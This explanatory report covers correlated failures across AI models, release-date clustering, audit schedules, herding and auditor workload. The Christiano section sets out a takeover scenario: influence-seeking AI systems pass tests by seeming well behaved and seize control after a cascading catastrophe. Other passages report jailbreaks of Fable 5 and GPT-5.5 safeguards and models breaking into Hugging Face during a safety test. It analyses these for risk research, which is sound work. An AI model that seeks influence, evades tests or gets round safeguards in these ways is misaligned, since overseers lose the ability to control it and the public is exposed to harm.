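# Correlated failures across AI systems released or audited on common schedules

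## What it means for AI systems to fail together

Failures are correlated when two or more systems fail together more often than they would if each failed independently. Nuclear engineers have long worried about such failures, since a backup pump helps little if whatever stops the main pump also stops the backup. Banks worry about borrowers defaulting together, and the concern has more recently extended to AI. A handful of companies build the most capable ("frontier") models, often release them within days of one another and send them to the same few outside testers. Some laws are also beginning to set common audit dates. Shared dates might make it more likely that several models fail together. But schedules might make little difference if the models would fail together anyway because they learn from similar data by similar methods. Nobody appears to have tested the effect of schedules on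 AI systems directly, so the debate relies on measurements of how models err and on experience from nuclear safety, financial auditing and drug review.

### Same input, same cause, same period

"Correlated" has three meanings in this debate, and it is easy to slide from one to another.

Two models can fail on the same input, and models given the same exam miss many of the same questions. Most AI research on correlated failures measures correlation this way because it is easy to do. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) found that on one leaderboard, when both models in a pair were wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports an average correlation of 0.77 between three models' forecasting errors.

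Two models can also fail from the same cause, such as a batch of bad training examples that both developers bought. They can also fail in the same period, such as the same week, regardless of the inputs or causes.

AI systems can fail on the same inputs without failing for the same reason. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) asked 15 models for rough numerical estimates, and the models erred on the same questions in the same direction. That pattern could come from similar training text, the way the questions were written, or mistakes in the answer key. An audit of the key flagged 5.5% of the questions, and removing them changed the models' average error per question by only 5.3%, so the key is probably not the main cause. The audit does not rule out the other two explanations. A question that is hard for everybody will cause many models to err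 even if they share no defect.

Even if two models fail on the same input, they may not fail in the same period. A benchmark gives every model the same set of test questions. In ordinary use, a shared error causes simultaneous harm only if both models are doing work where the error matters, the input reaches both at about the same time, and people act on the output before anyone catches the mistake. Suppose two medical models both give the wrong dose for a rare combination of illnesses. If one hospital sees such a patient in March and another in October, the developers may have fixed the error before the second case. By contrast, if someone posts a prompt online that switches off models' safeguards, thousands of people may try it on every available model the same afternoon. Benchmark results could look identical in both cases.

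Two models that have never made the same mistake can still fail together, for example when a power cut at a shared data centre stops both.

### Common cause, cascade and coincidence

Reliability engineers have standard terms for some of this. The IADC Lexicon's *Common-Cause Failure*, a glossary entry from the drilling industry, reproduces a definition from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), in which different items fail from the same direct cause within a relatively short time and "these failures are not consequences of each other". Electropedia's *common cause failures* (2015), from the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), requires a single cause but sets no time limit. The difference matters for a question about dates, because two models with the same flaw that break eight months apart count as a common cause failure under the IEC definition but not under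 the ISO one.

The IAEA, the United Nations' nuclear agency, offers a more useful definition in its work on digital control systems, which are probably the nuclear technology most similar to AI models. It splits the cause of a failure into a systematic fault and a specific event that triggers it. A latent fault, meaning one that no test or incident has revealed, can remain in several models for months without effect until the trigger occurs. A schedule could therefore affect whether the same fault escapes every test, or how many models with that fault are in service when the trigger occurs.

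In a cascade, one system's failure causes another to fail. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan et al., 2025) gives two invented examples, one of a cascade and one of a failure caused by a shared weakness. In the first, an AI agent that forecasts demand in a supply chain misreads "10.5K units" on a chart as "105K units". The purchasing agent then orders materials for 105,000 units, the planning agent rearranges the factory, and the logistics agent books a fleet of trucks. In the second, five fraud-detection agents are all variants of one underlying model. Fraudsters find a phrasing that the model misclassifies, and all five agents miss the fraud, though none of them misled the others. Worse, the system reports high confidence because the five agree.

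The two failures therefore need different remedies. A sanity check between forecasting and purchasing would have stopped the supply-chain cascade, but adding a sixth fraud agent built on the same underlying model would not have helped. Each example takes place within a single organisation, so they illustrate the mechanisms but are not evidence about rival developers.

*The Innovation Tax* (2026) makes the same distinction in banking, separating contagion through financial links from "algorithmic coupling", where banks make similar decisions because they use similar AI. Its formula assumes that the correlation between two banks rises with both banks' use of AI and with the overlap in their vendors. *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk* (2025) obscures the distinction by putting models that fail in "synchronized, or connected, ways" into a single category. Real events may combine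 both kinds of failure. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) describes shared models or data producing errors that institutional dependencies then pass on.

Systems sometimes fail together by chance, so a single month with multiple failures is weak evidence of a shared cause. If ten systems each have an independent 0.1 chance of failing in a given month, two or more will fail in the same month about 26% of the time.

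### A worked example

If two models each have a 0.1 probability of failing in a given period, and their failures are independent, the probability that both fail in that period is 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01.

Now let the failures correlate. The usual measure for two yes-or-no events is the coefficient φ (phi), which here is 0 for independent failures and 1 for models that always fail together. Credit analysts use the same quantity for two borrowers. As the Open Risk Manual's *Default Correlation* sets it out, you take the probability that both default, subtract the product of the two separate probabilities, and divide by √(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂)). When both probabilities equal p, this rearranges to

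P(both fail) = p² + φp(1 − p).

With φ = 0.5 that gives 0.01 + 0.5 × 0.09 = 0.055, five and a half times the independent figure.

| | φ = 0 | φ = 0.5 | φ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither fails | 0.81 | 0.855 | 0.90 |
| Exactly one fails | 0.18 | 0.09 | 0 |
| Both fail | 0.01 | 0.055 | 0.10 |
| Expected number of failures | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 |

The bottom row stays the same because this kind of correlation bunches failures together without adding any. The top row improves because a correlated pair has more periods without an incident than an independent pair. Someone who counted only the periods with an incident would therefore think the correlated pair was safer.

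The value of φ also doesn't identify the mechanism. The middle column could come from a shared fault that makes both models fail with probability of about 0.053, if each model otherwise fails independently with probability 0.05. A cascade in which model B fails with probability 0.05 while model A is working and 0.55 once A has failed would produce exactly the same column. Distinguishing the two requires looking at the order of events or inside the systems.

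### Why the joint figure matters

The expected number of failures in the table stays at 0.2, but correlation still matters, mostly because people turn to a second system when the first has failed. Suppose a company keeps model B as a fallback for model A. Once A has failed, B also fails with probability 0.1 if the models are independent. If φ = 0.5, that probability rises to 0.55, so the fallback works less than half the time it is needed.

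Adding safeguards widens the gap between the risk from independent failures and the risk from correlated ones. In *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, Dung and Mai (2025) imagine ten safeguards that each have a one in ten chance of failing, where harm follows only if all ten fail. The chance of harm is one in ten billion if the failures are independent, but one in ten if they are perfectly correlated, the same as with a single safeguard. Dung and Mai discuss safety techniques, but the same arithmetic applies to models from different companies.

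When a second model is used as a checker, the content of the errors also matters, because the checker will approve a mistake it makes itself, whereas two different wrong answers at least produce a disagreement that serves as a warning. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) accounts for this by measuring how often both models give the same wrong answer, as a share of the paired answers in which at least one is wrong. Kim and colleagues found that a model grading others overstated the accuracy of models weaker than itself, because it marked the mistakes it shared with them as correct.

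Adding more models to a vote does not always correct their errors. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models got 84.3% of the questions right, compared with 90.5% for the best single model, even though at least one of the 15 had the right answer on 98.4% of them. Correlated errors may not explain the whole gap, since weak models may also lower the vote's accuracy.

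Simultaneous failures also strain society's capacity to respond. When one widely used model fails, its users can switch to another, and the people who handle incidents have only one problem to deal with. When two fail at once, switching stops working and there are too few people to help, so the damage may grow faster than the number of failures. Suppose, for illustration, that a double failure does ten times the harm of a single one. Expected harm is then 0.18 + 10 × 0.01 = 0.28 for the independent pair and 0.09 + 10 × 0.055 = 0.64 for the pair with φ = 0.5. It more than doubles, although the expected number of failures is the same.

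### Christiano's correlated automation failure

Taken to its extreme, this becomes a failure so wide that society cannot recover at all. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, described such a "correlated automation failure" in March 2019 in his essay *What failure looks like*. His argument runs roughly like this:

1. Training searches through a vast number of possible behaviours and keeps whatever scores well.
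2. Some of the resulting systems may seek influence for themselves. They will score well too, because good performance is a good way of gaining influence. Christiano says he does not know how common they would be.
3. Tests have trouble weeding them out. Favouring systems that seem well behaved rewards the seeming, and policing fails once the systems can outthink the police. Automated police come out of the same sort of training.
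4. Meanwhile the systems are useful, and society hands them more and more of its work. Some fail from time to time. People fix the small failures, perhaps so well that no medium-sized one ever serves as a warning.
5. Eventually society could not recover if many systems failed together. From then on, influence-seeking systems gain less by behaving as intended than by controlling what follows a catastrophe.
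6. A war, a natural disaster or a serious cyberattack knocks a few systems off course. Their failures enlarge the shock, which pushes other systems further from the conditions they trained in, and those fail as well. Frightened people make it worse.

Christiano distinguishes this from a very bad accident because the influence-seeking systems are still there afterwards, and people probably cannot get rid of them. He returned to the point in a 2021 interview on the podcast AXRP, arguing that once people have delegated work to AI on an enormous scale, they have no other options left and in time cannot reverse the change.

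In this scenario, Christiano assumes that nobody has solved "intent alignment", the problem of building AI that tries to do what its makers want. He also assumes that progress is gradual enough for AI to spread widely through the economy before things go wrong; with much faster progress, he expects the trouble to happen inside a single laboratory. Influence-seeking must also emerge in training and survive it, and dependence on the systems must be very hard to undo. Christiano argues about what could happen and presents no data. In the comments, he said his median outcome was that people solve intent alignment well enough to avoid catastrophe.

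The AI researcher Richard Ngo disputed step 5 in the comments under *What failure looks like*. He argued that the systems with the most influence also have the most to lose from a catastrophe, so they should police one another. The world might not recover if every national leader launched a coup on the same day, he wrote, but this is unlikely because the leaders have no way to coordinate. Wei Dai, another commenter, replied that strong coordination may be unnecessary. Many military commanders in China became warlords at around the same time, and AI systems might likewise each find that a catastrophe was the quicker or surer way to gain influence. Ngo granted that coordination would be fairly easy among systems as powerful as countries, but thought it would be difficult among systems as powerful as today's companies. The exchange did not settle how powerful the systems would be relative to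 their opponents, and that question should probably stay open.

Christiano's scenario is a same-period failure that combines the mechanisms: many systems share a disposition, an outside shock triggers failures, and the failures cascade. The shock sets the timing, and release dates and audits play no part. A schedule could still matter at step 3 if the same test, used everywhere at the same time, passed the same kind of system.

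### Four possible sources, three positions

AI systems from rival developers could fail together for four reasons. Developers who use similar data and methods may build the same flaw into their models. A common evaluator (an outside body that tests several developers' models) may miss the same flaw in all of them. Herding, in which developers copy or react to one another's dates or methods instead of choosing separately, may lead them all to take the same shortcut. Finally, a shared release date or audit window (the period in which someone examines a model or its developer) may overload the examiners or put many models with an undiscovered fault into use at once.

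People can accept all four as possible and still disagree about how common schedules affect the risk of correlated failure. One position is that they raise it, so spacing out releases and audits would make everyone safer. Another is that shared data, methods and evaluators explain nearly all correlated failure, and the same models would fail together on any schedule. The third is that common dates and tests lower the risk, because examiners who see many models side by side can spot a shared fault and have every developer fix it.

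## How closely AI releases and audits share dates, and why

All three positions assume that AI developers' releases and audits share dates. This is partly true of releases, since OpenAI and Anthropic released competing models on the same day at least twice in 2026. There is much less evidence that audits share dates.

### The record of releases

A model's release date can be ambiguous. OpenAI released its GPT-5.6 models to a small group of partners on 26 June 2026, the date on its *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026), and to the public on 9 July. Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 on 9 June, suspended it after a government order three days later, and restored it on 1 July.

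The table below lists only the closest cases. It uses the day ordinary customers could first use a model, and it includes the return of Fable 5. The last column names the developers whose own pages confirm the date, either Anthropic's *Release notes* or OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*. The other dates come from press reports.

| Date | Releases | Gap | Confirmed by |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 August 2025 | gpt-oss (OpenAI); Claude Opus 4.1 (Anthropic) | Probably the same day | OpenAI |
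| 5 February 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6; GPT-5.3-Codex | Minutes | OpenAI |
| 16 and 23 April 2026 | Claude Opus 4.7; GPT-5.5 | One week | Anthropic |
| 30 June to 9 July 2026 | Claude Sonnet 5 (30 June); Fable 5 restored (1 July); GPT-5.6 Sol (9 July); Grok 4.5 (SpaceXAI) and Muse Spark 1.1 (Meta) in the same week as GPT-5.6 | Under two weeks | Anthropic, OpenAI |
| 1 and 3 September 2026 | Claude Fable 5.1; GPT-6 Astra | Two days | Anthropic |
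| 22 September 2026 | Claude Opus 5.5; GPT-6 Sol and Luna | Hours | Anthropic |
| 9 to 18 November 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2 (9th); Gemini 4 Carbon (10th), Hydrogen (12th) and Neon (18th) from Google; Qwen4-Max from Alibaba (16th); GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol (17th) | Launches on six days out of ten | Anthropic |

The February launches were the closest. Ropek (2026), in *OpenAI launches new agentic coding model*, reported that OpenAI followed Anthropic by minutes, and Tech Newsday's *OpenAI and Anthropic go head-to-head with same-day AI model launches* (2026) also put both launches on the same day. The September launches came within hours of each other, according to Nolan (2026) in *What AI slowdown?*. The April launches were a week apart, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases "Spud" GPT-5.5 model* (2026).

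Two rows are less certain than the rest. The identifier of Claude Opus 4.1 ends in 5 August 2025, which may not be the launch date. The November dates, except Anthropic's, come from TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026), a roundup compiled from the vendors' pages. It gives 10 November as the launch date of Gemini 4 Carbon, but *OpenAI、Claude新旗舰同日曝光* (2026), a report on the Chinese news site Phoenix (凤凰网), already described Carbon as the world's top model on 2 November. Perhaps some users had early access.

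The November row is also incomplete. In the same week as Fable 5.2, Meta released a cheap model called Muse Ember and OpenAI offered GPT-6 Cyber to approved security customers, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model*.

### How much of this is chance

Companies that release often will sometimes collide without trying. Suppose two developers have *a* and *b* release days, scattered at random over *N* working days. That makes *a* × *b* pairs of release days, and each pair falls on the same date with probability 1/*N*. The expected number of matches is therefore

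λ = ab/N.

When matches are rare, the chance of at least one is about 1 − e^(−λ), where λ is the expected number of matches. With 10 and 12 releases a year across 250 working days, λ is 0.48 and the chance is about 38%.

The actual numbers for 2026 are similar. Amar Ujala's *एआई की रेस हुई तेज* (2026), a tally in an Indian Hindi-language newspaper, lists 14 models from OpenAI by 18 November, 12 from Anthropic, 11 from Google and 7 from Meta. But it counts models, and a company that launches three at once has only one launch date that could match another company's. OpenAI's 14 models launched on about 10 separate days, and Anthropic's 12 on about 12. The period had 230 weekdays.

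| Comparison, OpenAI and Anthropic | Expected matches | Known matches | Chance of at least that many |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same day, any weekday | 0.52 | 2 | 10% |
| Same day, if both launch only from Tuesday to Thursday | 0.87 | 2 | 22% |
| Within two working days, any weekday | 2.6 | 3 | 48% |

Two same-day launches in under eleven months is more than chance would predict, but not by enough to prove much. The middle row matters because both companies usually launch midweek. At least eight of OpenAI's ten launches and eight of Anthropic's twelve fell on a Tuesday, Wednesday or Thursday, and concentrating launches on fewer days makes accidental matches more likely. Anthropic does sometimes launch on a Monday or Friday, so the chance of at least two such matches is probably between 10% and 22%.

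Launching "within days" of a rival is even less remarkable. At this rate of release, two companies choosing dates at random would do it two or three times a year. Including Google and Meta, and counting each of their models as a separate launch, raises the chance that at least two of the four companies share a launch day to about 92%.

The result also depends on what counts as a release. OpenAI updated GPT-5.5 Instant, an existing model, on 28 May, the day Anthropic launched Claude Opus 4.8. Counting that as a third match lowers the probability of so many matches by chance to about 2%. But OpenAI's other updates would then have to count too. Its notes list four updates to Instant models between February and May, which brings the probability back up to about 4%, and any later updates would raise it further. A worse problem is that the test includes the February launches, which prompted people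 to ask about coincidences in the first place. Including them makes the test more likely to find a pattern.

The timing within the day is stronger evidence. If two companies launch on the same date, each at a random moment in an eight-hour working day, they land within 15 minutes of each other about 6% of the time. With 0.52 matching dates expected per period, a gap that short should occur about once in thirty such periods. However, companies may favour the same hour, when American customers and reporters are at their desks. If both always launched within the same hour, the 6% would become 44%. The February gap therefore suggests deliberate timing but doesn't establish it. The gap of hours in September adds almost nothing to the evidence of the shared date.

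OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex minutes after Opus 4.6 appeared, which is too little time to train or test a model. Any flaws in GPT-5.3-Codex were therefore there before Opus 4.6 came out. If OpenAI reacted that morning, it could only have changed the launch time.

### Why dates bunch

Reporters usually attribute the bunching to rivalry. Nolan took the September releases as a sign of it, and the prices are consistent with that reading. Anthropic said Opus 5.5 cost about 40% less to run than Opus 5, while OpenAI priced its new models at half its promotional rate for GPT-5.6. A company that keeps its old price while a competitor cuts may lose customers, so it has reason to respond quickly. Both companies had called for a slowdown in frontier development earlier that month, but they evidently still competed on cheaper models.

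To answer a rival's release within hours, a company needs a finished model and some warning, which leaks can provide. Over the weekend before 2 November, according to 凤凰网, a customer's bill showed GPT-6.2 Astra handling 19.8% of the account's usage, and people found a reference to "Claude Mythos 5.5" in Anthropic's code. GPT-6.2 Astra launched about two weeks later. But Anthropic launched Mythos 5.2 on 9 November, not 5.5, so a rival planning around that leak would have prepared for the wrong model.

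In pre-emption, a developer that expects a rival's launch releases first. In February, Anthropic may have hurried to get ahead of OpenAI, or OpenAI may have hurried to answer Anthropic. Either would have produced the same public record of two launches minutes apart, so only the dates each company had planned beforehand could distinguish pre-emption from reaction.

Shared hardware might also bring release dates closer together. Developers who receive a new generation of chips at about the same time could start training at about the same time and finish in the same season. This is plausible, but the reports on these launches don't connect them to chip deliveries, and training and testing times vary too much for hardware to make two launches fall on the same day. If hardware does matter, its effects would be hard to separate from those of shared schedules, because the same chips may also lead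 developers to build similar models.

Government clearance is the best-documented cause. Center for AI Safety's *AISN #76*, a newsletter from an AI safety nonprofit, gives the sequence:

1. On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released Fable 5. Amazon reportedly then found a jailbreak, a way round the safeguards, that let the model search for software vulnerabilities.
2. On 12 June the US government barred non-citizens from using it. Anthropic could not tell citizens from non-citizens, so it suspended everyone's access.
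3. On 26 June OpenAI limited GPT-5.6 to trusted partners, at the government's request.
4. On 30 June the government lifted its restrictions on Fable 5, and Anthropic restored it the next day.

GPT-5.6 reached the public on 9 July. Axios' *GPT-5.6 buzz builds with launch imminent* described both models as under government review for their cybersecurity abilities. Without the reviews, the public launches might have come on 9 and 26 June, 17 days apart. This assumes OpenAI would have gone public on 26 June, which seems likely. With the reviews, the models entered general service 8 days apart.

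Clearance doesn't explain the whole July cluster. The Center for AI Safety's *AISN #77* places Grok 4.5 and Muse Spark 1.1 in the same week as GPT-5.6 but mentions no government review of either. Officials also asked OpenAI to "stagger" its release, meaning that some customers should get the model before others, not that different developers should release on different dates. A permanent clearance system could bunch releases together if reviewers approved models in batches, or spread them out if reviewers took one model at a time.

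### Two theories of herding

Two economics papers from 1992 explain more precisely why people copy one another: *A Simple Model of Herd Behavior*, by Abhijit Banerjee, and *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades*, by Sushil Bikhchandani, David Hirshleifer and Ivo Welch. In both models, sensible people ignore what they privately know because other people's choices seem to outweigh it.

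To illustrate the model of Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch, suppose companies must decide, one after another, whether to adopt a safety method that either works or doesn't, with even odds at the start. Each company runs a private test that gives the right answer 60% of the time. Each can see what earlier companies decided, but not their test results.

1. Company A has only its own test, so it does whatever the test suggests. Say it adopts.
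2. Company B can infer that A's test was favourable. If B's test agrees, B adopts too. If it disagrees, the two results cancel out and B tosses a coin.
3. Company C sees two adoptions. Suppose C's own test is unfavourable. A's test was certainly favourable and B's probably was, so C still puts the chance that the method works at about 53%, and adopts.
4. Company D knows that C would have adopted whatever its test showed. C's decision therefore tells D nothing, which leaves D in the same position that C was in. D adopts, and so does everyone after it.

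This is an informational cascade (distinct from the cascades of failures described earlier). It starts as soon as the visible choices outweigh any one private test, and after that, later choices add no new information. With tests that are 60% accurate, the companies eventually settle on the wrong choice about 37% of the time, barely better than the 40% error rate of a single test. If 101 companies had pooled their results and gone with the majority, they would have been wrong about 2% of the time.

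In Banerjee's model, only one of many options pays off, and some people have no private information. Once two people have picked the same option, others join them even if their own information points to an option nobody has tried. The loss is the same, because the followers' choices don't reveal what they know.

These models fit release dates poorly. In both, a person's payoff depends on choosing correctly, not on how many others make the same choice. A release date has no correct answer in that sense, and its value depends heavily on what rivals do, because they compete for the same customers in the same week. The models also apply only when later movers have time to see earlier choices and learn from them, which is hardly possible when launches are minutes apart. Companies that launch together are probably racing each other rather than learning from each other.

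Safety methods fit the theory better, because whether a given test would catch a dangerous model is an uncertain question with a right answer. Companies also publish their policies at different times, so later companies can read the earlier policies, and they usually keep at least some of their evidence private. If the theory applies, a modest amount of new public evidence can overturn a cascade, because one can rest on as few as two tests.

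### Similar safety policies

The most useful evidence on copied methods is METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). METR is a nonprofit that tests frontier models, and it compared the policies in which twelve developers set out how they will assess and limit severe risks. It looked for nine elements:

| Element | Policies that include it (of 12) |
|---|---|
| Safeguards on how people can use a model | 12 |
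| Accountability, such as outside or board oversight | 12 |
| A process for updating the policy | 12 |
| Security against theft of the model | 11 |
| Capability thresholds that trigger new safeguards | 9 |
| Conditions for halting deployment | 9 |
| Timing and frequency of evaluations | 9 |
| Conditions for halting development | 8 |
| Efforts to draw out a model's full abilities in tests | 7 |

On average, a policy contains about 82% of the list. Some policies also set similar thresholds. Anthropic's, in the version METR used, covers models that significantly help people with basic technical backgrounds make and use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. OpenAI's "High" threshold covers meaningful help to novices in creating known biological or chemical threats. Microsoft's covers help to people with moderate skill, such as a science education, but also help to experts with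 new threats. Meta instead starts from particular harmful outcomes and asks how far a model would enable them.

The policies also cover similar threats. Eleven of the twelve mention biological, chemical or related weapons. Only Google DeepMind and NVIDIA list persuasion or manipulation, and only DeepMind, Naver and xAI list misalignment or loss of control. A model unusually good at manipulating people could therefore satisfy most of these policies without being tested for manipulation, though companies may test for dangers that their policies leave out.

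Some of this similarity may be herding. METR introduced the idea of such policies in 2023, and the first appeared that September. In May 2024, sixteen companies promised at a summit in Seoul to publish one, and four more joined later. But companies that make the same promise will produce similar documents even if they don't copy each other. Regulation also makes the policies more alike. Signatories to the European Union's code of practice are expected to define measurable tiers of risk, and California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish a framework that covers thresholds. Careful people working separately might also arrive at several of the same elements, because almost any serious safety policy would include safeguards.

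The twelve policies are most alike in their outline, but their differences are evidence against simple copying. In five of them, METR found nothing it could credit about drawing out a model's full abilities, and a test that doesn't do this can easily miss a danger. METR also notes that xAI and Magic rely on numerical benchmarks much more than most, while NVIDIA and Cohere emphasise risks in particular fields.

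### What the law fixes

A law can give developers a common date by setting either the day a duty begins or the day by which an audit must be complete. Only an audit deadline, or a fixed period for the audit, would put every developer in the same audit window.

Illinois comes closest. AISN #77 describes Senate Bill 315, which the governor signed in the summer of 2026, as the first state law to require annual independent third-party audits of AI developers. The audits begin in 2028. That gives developers the same first year, but "annual" alone doesn't fix a month, and much depends on how the rule works in detail:

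- If every audit is due by the same day each year, all the developers' audits will probably crowd into the months before it.
- If each audit is due within twelve months of the last, developers may start together and then drift apart, because one that finishes early brings its own next deadline forward.
- If the clock starts when a company first grows large enough for the law to cover it, the dates will differ from the beginning.

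It would be a mistake to cite the Illinois law as a common audit date without knowing which of these applies.

California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act are both older than the Illinois law, so if Illinois was the first state to require such audits, neither of them does. SB 53 does require developers to publish a transparency report alongside a new frontier model. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, argued that SpaceXAI may have broken that rule with Grok 4.5. Because these reports are due when models are released, they will cluster whenever releases do. The RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 for every developer it covers, but that date is the start of a duty, not an audit deadline.

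The EU AI Act began to apply to general-purpose models on 2 August 2025, which gave their developers another common starting date. Under its code of practice, signatories set risk tiers for a model, including at least one that the model hasn't reached. This suggests that developers assess each model separately, at times that depend on when each developer has a model to assess.

The clearest case so far of two rival models being examined at once came from the White House rather than any of these laws. From 26 to 30 June 2026, US officials were assessing both Fable 5, which was still under restriction, and GPT-5.6, which was already in limited preview.

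## The case that common schedules raise the risk

When several developers send models to the same evaluators in the same fortnight, the evaluators have to divide their staff and computing power among the models. Each model gets a shorter test, and more faults get through. This is the main argument for spacing out releases and audits. Even if the evaluators have plenty of time, developers who launch together can't learn from each other's mistakes, and customers end up relying on several new models at once.

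### How shared dates could do harm

An evaluator that could spend four weeks on a lone model might have only one week for each of four models that arrive together. If each week of testing has an even chance of finding a particular fault, the evaluator would miss it one time in 16 with four weeks of testing, but half the time with only one.

Crowding doesn't have to shorten tests. An evaluator that can delay a launch can test the models one at a time, which delays the developers but keeps the tests as thorough. An evaluator that knows the dates months ahead can hire people or start some of the work early. The argument is strongest when the launch date is fixed, the evaluator has no say over it, and trained testers are scarce.

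The second mechanism is that common schedules leave developers less time to learn from each other's releases. Many faults are found only after the public starts using a model. A developer whose similar model is still a month from launch can check for the same fault and fix it before release, but if both models launched the same morning, both are already in use. Staggering releases helps only if the gap is longer than the time it takes to find the fault, tell the other developer and fix it, so spacing two launches a few days apart might achieve very little.

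The gap between the releases of Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 in June 2026 may have helped US officials apply what they learned from the first model to the second. They already knew about the Fable 5 jailbreak when they asked OpenAI to limit the release of GPT-5.6. If both models had gone public on the same day, officials could not have used that knowledge, though they might have restricted GPT-5.6 anyway.

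The third mechanism is that models released together can go through their riskiest period together, even if no evaluator is hurried and the models share no fault. Suppose a new model has a 10% chance of a serious failure in its first month and a 2% chance in its second, because its developer fixes problems as they appear. A company uses one model and keeps another as a fallback. If it replaces both at once, the chance that both fail in the same month is 1% in the first month and 0.04% in the second, or about 1.04% in total. If it replaces one of them a month later, so that a new model is always paired with an older one, the total is about 0.4%. The expected number of failures is the same in both cases.

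But customers don't have to adopt a model on the day it comes out. Even when many new models arrive in the same week, a company can keep its previous model as a fallback for as long as the developer offers it. Releases close together are more dangerous for people whose software switches to the newest model automatically, and for everyone if developers retire old models soon after launching new ones.

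### What AI evaluators reported in 2026

Evaluators complained about a lack of time. In July 2026, Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* reported that some had far less time with models before release than they used to, in some cases days instead of weeks. They often had to share a single connection to a model with other testers, and they hit its request limit before they could finish a large evaluation.

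Crowding would produce these problems, but the evaluators gave other reasons for them. Lawrence Chan, a former METR researcher, told Axios that companies give outsiders access voluntarily, so evaluators have to stay on good terms with them. He thought the short testing periods, limited access and expensive benchmarks all followed from that. A company could restrict access just as much if no other company launched that month. The crowding on the shared connection comes from many testers working on one model, so spacing out the launches of different models wouldn't relieve it.

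Money is also short for reasons unrelated to the calendar. Chris Canal, who runs the testing company EquiStamp, said a client wanted a harder cybersecurity benchmark built on serious, unpublished software flaws. Knowledge of one such flaw can cost $50,000 to $100,000, no matter how many models need testing that month, and he would be bidding against the Russian and North Korean governments.

Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) describes a more specific problem that the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, had with GPT-5.5 in April 2026. AISI rated the model the most capable in the world on individual cyber tasks. It could complete a simulated 32-step attack on a company network that would take an expert an estimated 20 hours. OpenAI nevertheless planned to sell a version to the public and rely on safeguards to block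 dangerous requests. After six hours of expert work, AISI found a universal jailbreak that got round them. OpenAI said it had dealt with the problem, and that in its own tests the final safeguards blocked every serious cyber jailbreak it had verified. AISI could not properly test that final version.

GPT-5.5 may have been perfectly safe, as Transformer acknowledges. But the public had only OpenAI's word that it had successfully repaired the safeguards meant to justify a public release.

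AISI could have been short of staff that month, because GPT-5.5 came out a week after Claude Opus 4.7 and AISI also had access to Mythos, a powerful model that Anthropic had not released to the public. However, Transformer's complaint is that OpenAI had no obligation to wait for AISI or follow its advice, and it doesn't blame the timing of other releases. A late change to the safeguards could have left too little time for a second test even if no other developer had launched anything that spring.

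The AI evidence therefore points to pressure on each release separately. Bunching may make it worse, and the testers' complaints appeared only weeks after the cluster of launches in early July, but nobody in these accounts names bunching as a cause. To show that bunching matters, someone would have to compare the testing time evaluators get in crowded weeks and in quiet ones.

Release dates may also become less important to safety. Shortly after OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face during a safety test, Marius Hobbhahn, the head of the evaluation company Apollo Research, argued that a misaligned model could do harm during training or a developer's internal tests, long before its public release. If evaluators moved their work into the training period, their workload would depend on when developers trained their models, and those dates might be more or less clustered than launch dates.

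### Auditors in the busy season

The accounting profession has studied workload compression, the concentration of an auditor's work in one period because its clients share a deadline. More than 65% of listed American companies end their financial year in December, so their auditors do much of the work between January and March.

López and Peters (2012) compared companies whose financial year ended in December with other companies, using 8,384 firm-years (one company in one year) from 2006 to 2009. The December companies had larger abnormal accruals, the part of reported profit that comes from accounting judgements and that a statistical model can't explain by the company's business. They were also more likely to meet or just beat certain earnings targets. Both are signs that an auditor may have let managers manipulate the figures. The differences were greater where more of the auditor's clients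 had the same year-end, as we would expect if crowding weakens audits.

These are only indirect signs of a bad audit, since a company can have unusual accruals for honest reasons. The measure of compression is also rough. It is the share of the fees charged by an auditor's local office that year that came from clients with the same year-end. Heo, Kwon and Tan (2021), in *Auditors’ Responses to Workload Imbalance and the Impact on Audit Quality*, point out that fees reflect competition between auditors as well as hours of work. A shared year-end also doesn't prove that the audits overlapped, because an office can spread them over three months.

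Heo and colleagues had better data, because South Korean law requires auditors to publish the dates of their fieldwork and the hours staff of each rank worked. They studied 1,016 audits for the 2014 financial year. They counted a date as busy for an audit firm if more than 20% of its clients' audits were under way, and they counted an audit as busy-season if at least 70% of its fieldwork fell between the season's first and last dates. Accounts audited in the busy season had larger discretionary accruals (a similar measure) and more misstatements (errors in the published accounts).

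Staffing records show that audit firms cut the hours of senior auditors during the busy season, which may explain the drop in quality. These auditors have more than three years' experience and do much of the fieldwork. Partners and juniors worked about as many hours on each audit as at other times. Quality fell less where senior and junior auditors did a larger share of the work, and also where the firm had completed more of the audit before the year ended. Firms knew the rush was coming but did not do more of this early work for their busy-season clients. An AI evaluator with a fixed annual deadline might be equally slow to adapt.

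A third study, *The effect of changing fiscal year-ends on audit fees and audit quality* (Pacheco Paredes and Wheatley, 2019), examined companies that changed their year-ends. Companies that moved out of the busy season paid lower fees, and their auditors needed less effort. Audit quality was no different after the change, although it should have improved if crowding harms audits.

This objection is serious because companies don't choose their year-ends at random. Retailers, for example, often close their books in January, after the Christmas rush. A comparison between companies with December year-ends and others may therefore reflect differences between kinds of business. Following the same company through a change of year-end removes many of those differences, but not all, since the company may have made the change because of a merger or a new strategy that also affects its accounts. A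 finding of no difference can also mean that the measure of quality was too crude to detect one.

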